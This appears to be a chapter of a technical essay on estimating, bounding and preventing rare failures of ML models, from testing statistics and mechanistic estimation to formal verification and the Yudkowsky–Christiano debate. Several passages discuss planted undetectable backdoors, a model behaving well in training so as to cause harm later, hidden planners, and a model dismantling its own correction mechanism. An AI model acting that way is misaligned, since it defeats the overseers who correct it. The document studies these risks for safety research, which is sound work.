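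The two results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Althoubi compared the same model with reasoning on and off, while Hägele and colleagues mostly compared longer and shorter reasoning. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, the share of variance fell slightly in every model but one, which fits Althoubi's finding. The proprietary models they tested date from 2025, and newer ones may have a different mix of errors.

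Hägele and colleagues expect that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will tend to be inconsistent, like industrial accidents, rather than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their tasks had clear targets, and they note that bias could dominate if the training objective is wrong. Their measure also averages over questions, so rare systematic errors barely affect it. In the voting example, the model errs in 10% of runs on most inputs and in 90% of runs on the other 1%. Variance makes up 83% of its total squared error, so its errors would be mostly random by their measure, yet no number of votes would bring its error rate below 1%.

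## Estimating and ruling out errors that testing does not find

No number of votes will correct a systematic error on one input in a billion, and ordinary testing will probably never reveal it. But testers can put an upper limit on how common such errors are.

Suppose a model fails on a random input with probability p. It gets through n independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np reaches ln 20, or about 3. After n tests without a failure, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that

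p ≤ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. To show that a failure rate is below one in a billion, a tester needs three billion tests without a failure. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need 4.7 billion tests in total. The test inputs also have to come from the same distribution as the inputs in use.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli worked out what such targets mean for software that controls aircraft or nuclear reactors. A typical requirement is a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. That is an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures, or more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the software meets the target would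 take three times as long. To meet the target, a program that handles ten inputs a second can fail on at most about three inputs in 10¹⁵.

Testing is easier for a program that seldom receives inputs but can process them quickly. In one of Butler and Finelli's calculations, a program that gets one input a month and can be tested on each in a tenth of a second would need only 16 days of testing. Language models can also process test inputs faster than users type them. But the tester has to decide whether each output is right, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often makes a test take longer than normal operation.

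Engineers have tried to avoid long tests by extrapolating from how a program's failure rate falls as they fix bugs. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing.

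Another idea is to run several separately written programs and compare their outputs. If two programs each fail on one input in 100,000, and the failures are independent, they fail together on one in ten billion. But confirming a joint failure rate this low takes as many tests as confirming the same rate for a single program. The models in the previous section that chose the same wrong answers show that failures can be far from independent.

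Tests of language models usually fall far short of these numbers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) reports that evaluations typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A thousand tests without a failure put the failure rate below 0.3%, which still allows up to three million failures in a billion queries. To find out whether the rate is lower, researchers need information beyond a count of passes and failures.

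### Sampling where failures are common

*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a distribution q under which failures are common, and then corrects for having done so. If D(x) is the probability of input x in ordinary use,

Pr_D(failure) = E_{x∼q} [ (D(x)/q(x)) · fail(x) ]

where fail(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. A failure that q makes a million times as probable therefore counts for only a millionth.

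In the 30-bit example, suppose a tester has a rough idea of the string s on which the all-zero function fails. The tester draws strings in which each bit matches s with probability 0.9. About 4.2% of these strings are s itself, and each occurrence gets a weight of about 2.2 × 10⁻⁸. A thousand samples then estimate the true failure rate of 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ with a standard error of about 15%. Random sampling would need tens of billions of strings to reach the same precision.

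If the tester's idea is wrong, and each bit matches s with probability 0.1 instead, s comes up about once in 10³⁰ samples, so the estimate will almost certainly be zero. It is still technically unbiased, because s has an enormous weight in the very rare cases when it appears.

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes this as a general limitation. The new distribution has to cover every region where the model fails, and building such a distribution generally requires the information the tester is looking for. The method also produces many failures during testing, which may be unacceptable when each one does real damage.

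### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, estimate the probability of rare failures without having to observe one. Because a model's answers vary between runs, each query has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds to it with some unwanted behaviour. A query that looks safe after one attempt may have an elicitation probability of one in a million. For a specific piece of harmful text, the researchers can calculate this number from the probability the model assigns to each token.

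They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They then assume that for high scores

ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

and fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. It describes a large family of distributions, though not all.

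Suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 queries, the query at the top 1% mark has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the one at the top 0.1% mark has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its size. On the fitted line, it shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, to about 2.7 for 10,000 queries, 1.8 for 100,000 and 1.2 for a million. The worst of a million queries would then produce the behaviour about 6.5% of the time, compared with about 0.01% for the worst query in the evaluation.

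Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest among 90,000. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

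The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the work, also reports tests with multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as seeking power. The average error in the forecast probability in these tests was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for simpler methods.

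These forecasts assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as evaluation queries, and that attackers don't adapt to the model. Even a perfect forecast isn't an upper limit, because the method predicts the level that one query in n exceeds. Schwarzer and Niekum note that the worst of n queries will exceed that level about 63% of the time.

Schwarzer and Niekum also analysed when the forecasts go wrong. With ten fitted scores, the method tends to overestimate the worst case, which is the safer error. It can underestimate badly when a rare type of input is much more dangerous than the rest and the evaluation contains none of that type. In one of their experiments, an agent crosses a small grid, and about 0.15% of the grids are full of traps. An evaluation was expected to contain 0.15 such grids and a deployment about three, so the evaluation contains none about 86% of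 the time, while the deployment includes at least one about 95% of the time. The string s is an extreme case, because a sample without it contains no errors to extrapolate from.

Their remedy is to train the model so that its failures become more predictable. At first, this often made models predictable by making them worse, so the researchers blocked any change that would raise the risk on an input. In a test where a small language model had to keep a password secret, the squared error of the forecast then fell by a factor of about 60, and the worst prompts became far less likely to make the model reveal the password. The rare inputs in both experiments were artificial, and the researchers put them in the training data. It is unclear how well the method would work for a dangerous type of input that nobody has thought of.

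### Estimating failure rates from the weights

Importance sampling needs examples of failure, and extrapolation needs near-failures. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, has been trying to estimate a failure rate without either, by deriving it from the network's weights, which its researchers call *mechanistic estimation*. Their 2024 proposal starts with a distribution over inputs and approximates the distribution of values it produces in the first layer, then the second, and so on up to the output. The final distribution gives an estimate of how often the network fails, without running the network on any inputs.

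The simplest version approximates the values in each layer by a normal distribution with the right means and covariances. Suppose 100 units each apply ReLU to an independent standard normal input, and the network fails if their outputs add up to more than 75. Each output has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. The sum therefore has a mean of 39.9 and a standard deviation of 5.84, so 75 is about six standard deviations above the mean. The estimated failure rate is about one in a billion.

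The true rate is about 50 times as high, because ReLU outputs are skewed towards large values and a normal distribution has no skew. An approximation can fit most of a distribution well and still be far off in the tail. More accurate approximations also track skew and other departures from normality.

The proposal identifies two deeper problems. One is that working layer by layer discards information about how the network computed each value. Suppose a network computes some complicated yes-or-no function of the input, later computes the same function again, and outputs 1 if the results match. The results always match, but an estimator that treats them as independent coin tosses estimates that they match only half the time.

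The other problem is how to treat combinations of internal values that no input could produce. If an estimator gives them some probability, it can be wrong about a network that checks its own values for consistency, because the estimator will predict that the check sometimes fails. If the estimator excludes them, it has to describe a real distribution of inputs, so it can't use a small risk of failure to express uncertainty about whether any failing input exists.

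There is also a computational barrier, because accurately estimating how often an arbitrary function outputs 1 is at least as hard as the hardest problems in NP, for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. The researchers argue that estimates can be useful without being accurate in every case. Suppose a model fails whenever its input satisfies 200 logical conditions, each of which rules out one in eight inputs. If the conditions were random, multiplying the probabilities would give a sensible estimate of (7/8)²⁰⁰, or about 2.5 in a trillion. But if training selected conditions that are easier to satisfy together, that estimate could be far too low. The researchers hope to correct it using the same information that the training process used.

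Their main concern is a model that behaves well in training in order to cause harm later. They expect such a model to slip up and cause harm much more often than a harmless model would by accident, so even a rough estimate could tell the two apart. The estimate requires an input distribution that includes the situations in which the model would cause harm, and a reliable automatic test for catastrophic outputs. They say nobody knows how to build such a test.

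*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) was the first experimental comparison of these approaches. Wu and Hilton used Transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions of random text. For each combination, they picked 256 tokens that the model would rank first with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They measured the true probabilities by running the model about 4.3 billion times, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, in which ordinary sampling would almost never produce the chosen token.

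Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling that used gradients to find inputs more likely to produce the chosen token. The most sophisticated alternative split the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and treated them as independent. The first part from any run could then be paired with the second part from any run, so 65,536 runs gave about 4.3 billion artificial samples.

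The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* found that both forms of importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the recombination method. A simple normal approximation was barely better than guessing the same probability every time. Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by its ratio to the truth, and penalised a tenfold underestimate almost five times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate. Before scoring, they adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to known answers, which a tester wouldn't have in practice. They add that more advanced sampling methods might have done better still.

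Importance sampling can't be the best method for every model. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function with a 256-bit output. Nobody can feasibly find an input that leads to a chosen output, but we can estimate the probability of that output at 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷, by treating the function as random. Their experiments were limited to single output tokens and to texts in which each token is independent of the others, whereas a harmful plan would involve long sequences of outputs.

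The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) set a more definite goal, that a mechanistic estimate should be at least as accurate as random sampling for any network, given the same computing time. The estimator may use an explanation of the network's structure that is at most a constant factor longer than the network's list of weights. A program could build this explanation during training, and people wouldn't need to understand it. The researchers expect that an estimator that never does worse than sampling would do much better on networks with a lot of structure, including trained ones.

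Estimating a trained network's error rate from its weights has so far been difficult even for tiny networks. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a 10-parameter network and lists of two numbers, the researchers derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from the weights with a handful of calculations, where sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. For a 32-parameter network that is right 98.5% of the time on lists of three, their method roughly matched sampling.

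The researchers only partly understand a 432-parameter network for lists of ten. They identified what several of its 16 hidden units compute, and used the idea to build a better network by hand, with 99% accuracy compared with 95.3% for the trained one. But they couldn't use this understanding to produce an estimate of the trained network's accuracy that is competitive with sampling. Errors on nearly 5% of inputs aren't rare, and testing 10,000 random lists would measure the rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. The researchers say that matching sampling on most of the larger networks in the collection would be a major breakthrough.

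They have had more success with untrained networks. Their paper *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies ordinary layered networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Like the 2024 proposal, the method works layer by layer. It describes the distribution at each layer by its *cumulants*, a series of statistics that starts with means and covariances and continues with skew and higher-order relationships between units.

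Estimating the average output of a network with n units per layer, with an error of about ε, takes time proportional to n²/ε² by sampling and n/ε² by the new method. The proof covers the average over random weights as n grows very large, with a fixed number of layers. According to Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the advantage also appears at ordinary sizes. With four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions were more accurate than sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They often took longer to run, because the researchers hadn't optimised the code for their hardware.

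The advantage was larger for rare events. With about as much arithmetic as N runs of the network, the method sometimes estimated probabilities of 1/(100N) to within 30%. For example, with about as much arithmetic as a million runs, it could estimate the probability of an event that happens once in 100 million runs, which a million random samples would miss 99% of the time.

None of this yet applies to the models people use. In a wide random network, departures from a normal distribution are small and follow a predictable order of importance, so the estimator can ignore most of them. Training can make particular higher-order relationships important, and the estimator would need information about which ones. The researchers hope to supply it by updating an explanation with every training step. By 2025 they had made partial progress on networks with two layers of weights in which only the second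 is trained.

### Proving that an error cannot occur

An estimate can be wrong, and even an accurate one leaves some failures possible. For certain models, a computer can instead search the whole domain without checking inputs one at a time. Wei, Nair and colleagues, in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, calculate the *maximum deviation* between a model f and a trusted reference model f₀:

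max_{x∈C} D(f(x), f₀(x))

Here D measures the difference between two outputs, and C is the set of all inputs that the model could conceivably receive. This is the uniform error on C, with the reference model in place of the target function. It does not depend on how probable each input is, so a patient with a body temperature of 27°C counts as much as one at 37°C.

The calculation is easy for decision trees, which test one feature at a time and give a fixed output for each combination of results. A tree with 100 possible endings divides the inputs into 100 boxes. If the reference model is a tree with 50, there are at most 5,000 overlaps between boxes, and comparing the two outputs in each overlap gives the exact maximum difference over an infinite number of inputs. The calculation is also easy for linear models because the difference between two linear models is itself linear, so each feature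 can be set independently to whichever end of its range increases the difference.

Wei and colleagues obtain upper and lower limits for combinations of many trees, and these limits tighten as the computation continues. For neural networks, they cover only general-purpose search methods and leave other approaches to future work. They warn that a large deviation isn't necessarily a mistake, because the new model may have learned something the reference lacks.

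Neural networks with ReLU activations are harder to check because each unit can be active or inactive. For any fixed pattern of active units, the network is linear and easy to check, but n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns. Verification programs reduce the work by calculating the range of each unit's input. If a unit's input is always positive over the region of interest, the program needs to consider only the active case for that unit.

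These ranges can be too wide, for the same reason that layer-by-layer estimates go wrong. If two units both compute the same number between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the ranges alone allow any difference from −1 to 1. Ranges that are too wide can prevent a proof but can't make a false claim appear true, whereas a probability estimate can be wrong in either direction.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used a more exact method to verify properties of networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 hidden units and only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so people could state what it should do over large parts of the domain. Verification programs have since handled much larger image classifiers. The 2022 edition of an annual competition for such programs included VGG16, which has about 138 million parameters.

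Proofs about large networks tend to cover much smaller regions. Wei and colleagues point out that most verification of neural networks concerns small neighbourhoods around particular inputs. A typical proof shows that changing one photograph by less than a certain amount won't change the label the network gives it. The proof doesn't show that the label is right, and it doesn't apply to other photographs.

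*Randomised smoothing* gives guarantees of this local kind for networks that are too large to analyse exactly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add normally distributed noise to many copies of an image and use the label that the network gives most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network gives a different label to at most a fraction μ of the copies, then the winning label can't change when the image moves by less than

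σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

in Euclidean distance. For a linear classifier, the section on adversarial examples used the same formula for the distance to the nearest error. A linear boundary turns out to be the worst case, so for any other network the winning label is at least as stable. The guarantee applies to the result of the vote and not to the network's answer on a single copy.

The fraction μ has to be estimated by sampling, so the rule of three limits the distance that smoothing can guarantee. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, μ is below 0.00003 with 95% confidence, and the guaranteed distance is about 4σ, or 1 when σ = 0.25. Doubling that distance with the same noise would take about six quadrillion copies. More noise also increases the distance, but it hides more of the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee correct answers for 49% of test photographs against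 changes of up to 0.5, a tiny fraction of the distance between two typical photographs.

All these methods need a *specification*, a precise statement of what the model should do. It is easy to write down that the label should stay the same within a given distance, but hard to write down that the label should be "beetle" if and only if the photograph contains a beetle, because a formal definition of a beetle in terms of pixels would already solve the problem. Most of what people want from a language model is hard to specify for the same reason. A reference model can serve as the specification, but then the proof shows only that the model agrees with the reference, including any mistakes the reference makes.

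### Answers that come with a proof

For some tasks, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) uses this to get a guarantee for each answer instead of for the whole model. A model is trained to give an answer and then prove to a separate checking program, the *verifier*, that it is right. The verifier is an ordinary algorithm with a mathematical guarantee that it accepts a wrong answer from any model, however trained, with at most a small probability.

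The experiments used the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. Suppose a model outputs 6 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, with the numbers −1 and 3 as proof. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. If the model had output 3 instead, no pair of whole numbers would have passed the second check, because every sum of this form is a multiple of 6.

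The guarantee against wrong answers holds for every input, including those that never appeared in training, but the model's ability to supply a proof is measured only as an average over a distribution. On a rare input the model may fail to convince the verifier, and the user then gets no answer. The Rejectron algorithm also refuses to answer some inputs, but the verifier can judge a single input without needing a large batch.

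A user still needs a fallback when a proof fails. The approach also works only for tasks with a verifier, which is again a form of specification. Mathematics and some programming tasks have one, but nobody has a verifier for whether following a piece of advice will turn out well.

### Deviations that nobody can find efficiently

Even unlimited access to a model may not be enough to find its errors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest company that trains a model for a customer. It proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that the company can plant a backdoor that lets it change the model's answer to almost any input by altering the input slightly. A customer who can only query the model can't feasibly find even one input on which it differs from an honestly trained version. For some simple kinds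 of network, a customer who can also read all the weights and the training data still can't tell which version they have.

Therefore, no general method can efficiently establish that an arbitrary finished model has no hidden deviations. This limits mechanistic estimation as well as testing. An efficient estimator that uses only the final weights can't reliably give a higher failure rate for the altered model than for the unaltered one, because its estimates could then be used to tell them apart.

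In the theorem, the company plants the deviations deliberately, using a secret that makes them hard to find. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training produces undetectable deviations, and nothing suggests that gradient descent would arrive at such a design by chance. The errors in earlier sections were often easy to find with a gradient or a trained adversary. The theorem also assumes that inspection begins after training. The Alignment Research Center wants to build its explanation during training, and a program that observed every step could detect the company planting the deviation.

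We can sometimes prevent the harm from a hidden error without finding it. The verifier for greatest common divisors rejects a wrong answer whether it results from bad luck or sabotage. The random queries in the previous section correct a parity program that is wrong on 1% of strings, even if the program's author chose those strings and kept them secret.

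## Whether every error must be prevented

Nobody can yet prove that a large model matches its target function on every input. How much this matters depends on the consequences of the remaining errors. Someone may notice and correct a wrong answer, but some errors could cause harm that no later correction can undo.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about this in 2018 while discussing Christiano's plan for building AI systems that are both highly capable and safe. Under the plan, many copies of a trained model work together to supervise the training of a more capable model, and the process then repeats.

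### The 2018 exchange

Yudkowsky expects gradient descent on human-labelled data to produce a function that mostly does what people intended but has "weird squiggles", like the errors that adversarial examples reveal in image classifiers. The inputs that trigger these squiggles are missing from the training data but look typical of it.

He also expects powerful systems to run into these inputs without an attacker. A system with a difficult goal has to search through many plans, and any plan that achieves the goal is unusual compared with a random one. Like best-of-n sampling with a very large n, this search can select inputs that rarely occurred in training.

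*Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes his claim that "you cannot iron out the squiggles" with any amount of computing power that could be available in practice. He predicted that Ian Goodfellow, an early researcher on adversarial examples, would not find a competitive form of supervised learning without such squiggles before people tried to build general AI with machine learning, but said he would happily see Goodfellow receive a billion dollars to try.

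If Yudkowsky is right, Christiano's plan has a problem at its first step, because a model with squiggles would help train the next one. Gradient descent has no aims of its own that could bias the result, but Yudkowsky argues that nobody can assume the same of a trained model capable enough to help with training.

Christiano agreed that a model trained only on normal inputs may do badly on strange ones. But under his plan, the model keeps training on whatever strange inputs the system generates. When the inputs shift, performance drops, and further training restores it. This works as long as developers can tolerate a small fraction of errors in the meantime.

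Correcting errors after they occur doesn't work for an error that prevents its own correction. Christiano's example is a model that responds to an unfamiliar input by dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it. He calls a failure catastrophic if people could never recover from it, even if it happened in a laboratory. He wants a guarantee against such failures that covers every input.

He thinks such a guarantee could be much easier to get than an exact match. Suppose a program recommends doses of a drug. The best dose may depend on a patient's weight, age and kidney function in ways that only a large model can learn. But if the smallest fatal dose for anyone is 50 milligrams, a limit of 10 milligrams on every recommendation prevents fatal overdoses, and one line of code can enforce it. The model will still get some doses wrong, and the limit does harm only when a patient needs more than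 10 milligrams.

In symbols, let C(x) be the set of irrecoverable outputs at input x. Christiano wants a small expected error, together with

h(x) ∉ C(x) for every x.

A small uniform error requires h(x) to be close to f(x) on every input, which is much stricter than necessary if most wrong outputs are recoverable.

His hope is justified only if leaving a wide margin around irrecoverable actions does not make the intended task much harder, and if training can distinguish models that leave this margin from models that would fail in some rare case.

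Christiano made a more specific prediction about adversarial examples. He expects that a network has to be larger, and so needs more data, to classify every slightly altered image correctly than to classify most of them correctly. He thinks adversarial training would probably make the network robust to such changes if it had enough capacity and data. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

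Christiano compared his aim to writing a cryptographic library. Such a library takes a lot of work at first, but users can later defend against faster computers by choosing higher security settings. He put the chance that alignment would scale this well at more than one in three, and understood Yudkowsky to put it at less than one in ten.

### How many mistakes an online learner makes

Christiano's claim about retraining relies on a guarantee from *online learning*. An online learner receives one input at a time, predicts the answer, and finds out the right answer before the next input arrives. The inputs don't have to come from a fixed distribution, and an opponent who knows how the learner works can choose them.

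The *halving algorithm* is the simplest example. Let H be a finite class of functions that contains the target f. The learner keeps a list of the functions in H that have been right on every input so far, and gives the answer that most of them give. Whenever this answer is wrong, at least half of the functions on the list were wrong too, and the learner removes them. After M mistakes, the list contains at most |H|/2^M functions. It always contains f, so |H|/2^M is at least 1, and therefore

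M ≤ log₂|H|

If H contains 2¹⁰⁰ functions, the learner makes at most 100 mistakes, however long it runs. This limit holds under any distribution shift, even when an opponent searches for inputs that cause errors, whereas the PAC bound for finite classes needs all inputs to come from one distribution.

The halving bound limits the number of mistakes, but not when they happen or how much harm each one does. Let H contain the all-zero function on 30-bit strings and every function that outputs 1 on exactly one string. If the target outputs 1 only on s, the learner makes at most one mistake, because the right answer at s rules out every other function. But that mistake can come after millions of correct answers, and learning from it doesn't help if the error is irrecoverable.

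The bound also becomes useless for very flexible classes. If H contains every yes-or-no function on 30-bit strings, log₂|H| is 2³⁰, so the bound allows about a billion mistakes, one for each string.

Sometimes no function in H is right every time. The learner can then reduce the weights of functions that err, instead of removing them, and choose its answers at random according to the weights. Its *regret* is the number of extra mistakes it makes compared with the best single function in H. With a suitable rule for changing the weights, the expected regret over T inputs is at most

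√(T ln|H| / 2)

For 2¹⁰⁰ functions and a million inputs, that is about 5,900 extra mistakes, or 0.6% of the inputs. For 100 million inputs, it is about 59,000, or 0.06%. As the number of inputs grows, the rate of extra mistakes falls towards zero, even though their total can keep growing.

Nobody could run the halving algorithm on a list of 2¹⁰⁰ functions, but Christiano claimed that all the evidence so far was consistent with neural networks achieving a regret bound in practice. He also noted that overseers can check a random sample of decisions. If they check 1%, a limit of 100 expected mistakes on the checked decisions implies a limit of 10,000 overall.

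The Go programs that kept losing to new adversaries after nine rounds of retraining don't fit this account very well. The theory guarantees that mistakes eventually become rare, but this may take a long time for a flexible model.

### An imitator that can ask for help

The halving algorithm learns from a mistake only after making it. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies a learner that can ask for help before it acts. The learner imitates a *demonstrator*, such as a person whose work it is taking over. It starts with a list of possible *policies*, each of which gives the probability of every action after any history of events. It assigns each policy a weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts.

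At each step, the imitator considers only the policies with the most weight, and a parameter α determines how many of these leading policies it considers. The probability that it takes an action is the lowest probability that any leading policy gives that action. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act instead. For example, if there are two possible actions and three leading policies give the first one probabilities of 40%, 50% and 60%, the imitator takes each action 40% of the time and asks for help 20% of the time. If any leading policy gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action by itself.

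Looking at one step shows why this is cautious. Let π(a) be the probability that the demonstrator would take action a, and θ the probability that the imitator asks for help. If the demonstrator's true policy is among the leading ones, the imitator takes action a by itself with probability at most π(a). The probability that it asks for help and the demonstrator then takes action a is θπ(a), so the total is at most (1 + θ)π(a). If θ never exceeds 1%, these factors compound over 1,000 steps as they did for texts of 1,000 tokens, so no event is more than about 21,000 times as probable as it would be with the demonstrator in charge throughout. An event with a probability of one in a trillion under the demonstrator would then have a probability of at most about 2 in 100 million.

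The imitator can't keep θ this low from the start, because it initially knows nothing about the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues prove that requests for help become rare over time. They also prove that events that would be very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator. If such an event has probability p under the demonstrator over t steps, its probability under the imitator is at most roughly

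t²s / (ln(1/p))³, where s = |A| · (24/w + 12) / α³

for very small p. Here |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the initial weight of the true policy.

This bound is very weak with realistic numbers. For two actions, 1,000 steps, w = ½ and α = 0.005, it falls below 100% only if p is less than about one in 10⁴²⁸⁰⁰. The bound is most useful for events the demonstrator would never cause, because it is then zero.

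The imitator did much better in simulation than the bound requires. It chose what kind of restaurant to recommend to three clients of a travel agency, who would leave for good if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client left, and the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or on about 4% of the recommendations.

The theorem assumes that the demonstrator's true policy is on the imitator's initial list, though Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a computational model of a real demonstrator will never be exactly right. It also assumes that the environment responds to an action the same way whoever chose it. The demonstrator has to be available whenever the imitator asks. The true policy has a chance of up to α/w of dropping out of the leading group at some point, and the bound doesn't cover what happens then. The developer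 therefore has to set α well below w without knowing w.

Cohen and Hutter argue more broadly, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, that an advanced imitator should imitate people well. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with such control would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and allowed extinction would therefore be imitating people extremely poorly.

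Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments for the opposite view, most of which involve some part of the imitator taking over its behaviour. One is based on a 2023 remark by Yudkowsky that a system able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. They reply that a simulated plan is only data inside the system, and nothing has to carry it out. Another argument is that a hidden planner could imitate people during training to act differently later. They reply that such a planner would do nothing useful during training except approve the imitation, so gradient descent would tend to replace it with something simpler. They admit that this reply depends on the network's architecture.

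Cohen and Hutter's main argument assumes that the imitation is good, but a model can imitate someone well on average and still act differently on rare inputs. Their argument does give some reason to expect most of those differences to be harmless, since a random mistake is unlikely to be part of a successful plan to take control. They think systems trained to pursue long-term goals are much more dangerous than imitators.

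In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky agreed that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy, and thought one that was only a little less intelligent would probably be safe too. But if the imitator's outputs were only numerically close to the person's, he expected the guarantee of trustworthiness to disappear quickly under attack. Even if people couldn't tell the imitator apart from a human, it could still have any harmful property that people can't detect.

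He also thinks that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, a Go program that plays exactly in the style of a historical master would be harder to build than one that beats him. Christiano replied that perfect imitation isn't plausible and that his plan doesn't rely on it.

### A test of the wide margin

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tested a wide margin on a small task. Most of them worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and Christiano had proposed the project. A language model received three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth without introducing a new injury to any character, since the study used such injuries to represent catastrophes.

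One model wrote candidate sentences, and a separate classifier with 304 million parameters scored each one for the risk that it introduced a new injury. The system discarded any sentence that scored above a threshold and tried another. Lowering the threshold widened the safety margin, and the researchers lowered it as far as they could without noticeably reducing the quality of the stories, to about 0.2%.

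At that threshold, the system discarded more than half of the candidates. People comparing filtered sentences with unfiltered ones preferred the filtered sentence 49.2% to 49.6% of the time, counting ties as half. With no loss of quality, the figure would have been 50%.

The researchers then tested the classifiers on 100,033 ordinary sentences, of which 2,447 contained new injuries. A classifier with no adversarial training missed two of those 2,447. On this task, a wide margin reduced the failure rate more than a thousandfold with almost no loss of quality. With so few misses, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6 in 100,000 sentences.

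Ziegler and colleagues also searched for failures and trained on them. In the first round, contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier failed to recognise. The researchers then had GPT-3 paraphrase these examples. For the last round, they gave the contractors a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The three rounds produced about 19,000 training examples.

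Adversarial training made failures harder to find. Without the tool, contractors needed an average of 20 minutes to find one in the original classifier and 44 minutes in the final one. With the tool, they needed 13 and 26 minutes. The training made no difference on ordinary sentences, where the final classifier also missed two injuries.

The remaining failures tended to be milder. In samples of ten, the worst failure of the original classifier implied that a character had lost a hand, while the worst failure of the final one only implied that a character's father had died earlier. But when the researchers themselves attacked the classifiers, they found more serious failures than the contractors had, including direct injuries.

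Ziegler later told the podcast host Filan, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped adversarial training would make the system far more reliable, and he thought the work had probably made little progress against some other kinds of attack. The researchers also added a note to their original announcement saying its tone had been too positive for such weak results.

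The experiment supports the first part of Christiano's hope, at least for stories, where the margin did little harm because most stories can continue well without a new injury. Ziegler and colleagues leave open whether other tasks are like this. The experiment supports the second part less, since people could still find failures in the final classifier in under an hour.

### Defining an irrecoverable error

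Even "injury" had unclear boundaries, and contractors often submitted borderline cases, especially against the more robust classifiers. Ziegler and colleagues also assumed that people could recognise a catastrophe in any example if they had time to examine it. That is reasonable for one sentence of a story, but the harm from a real-world decision may appear much later.

A safety margin against one kind of harm can cause another. In the drug example, a limit of 10 milligrams prevents fatal overdoses but could kill a patient who needs 20. Some tasks may have no cautious action that is safe for every input.

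In the interview with Ziegler, Filan raised the related concern that a system might avoid any obviously catastrophic action but steer events towards an unfamiliar situation and fail there. Ziegler answered that the steering itself should count as unacceptable, so the overseer would have to detect it. This answer widens the definition of catastrophe to include the steps that lead to it, which are harder to recognise.

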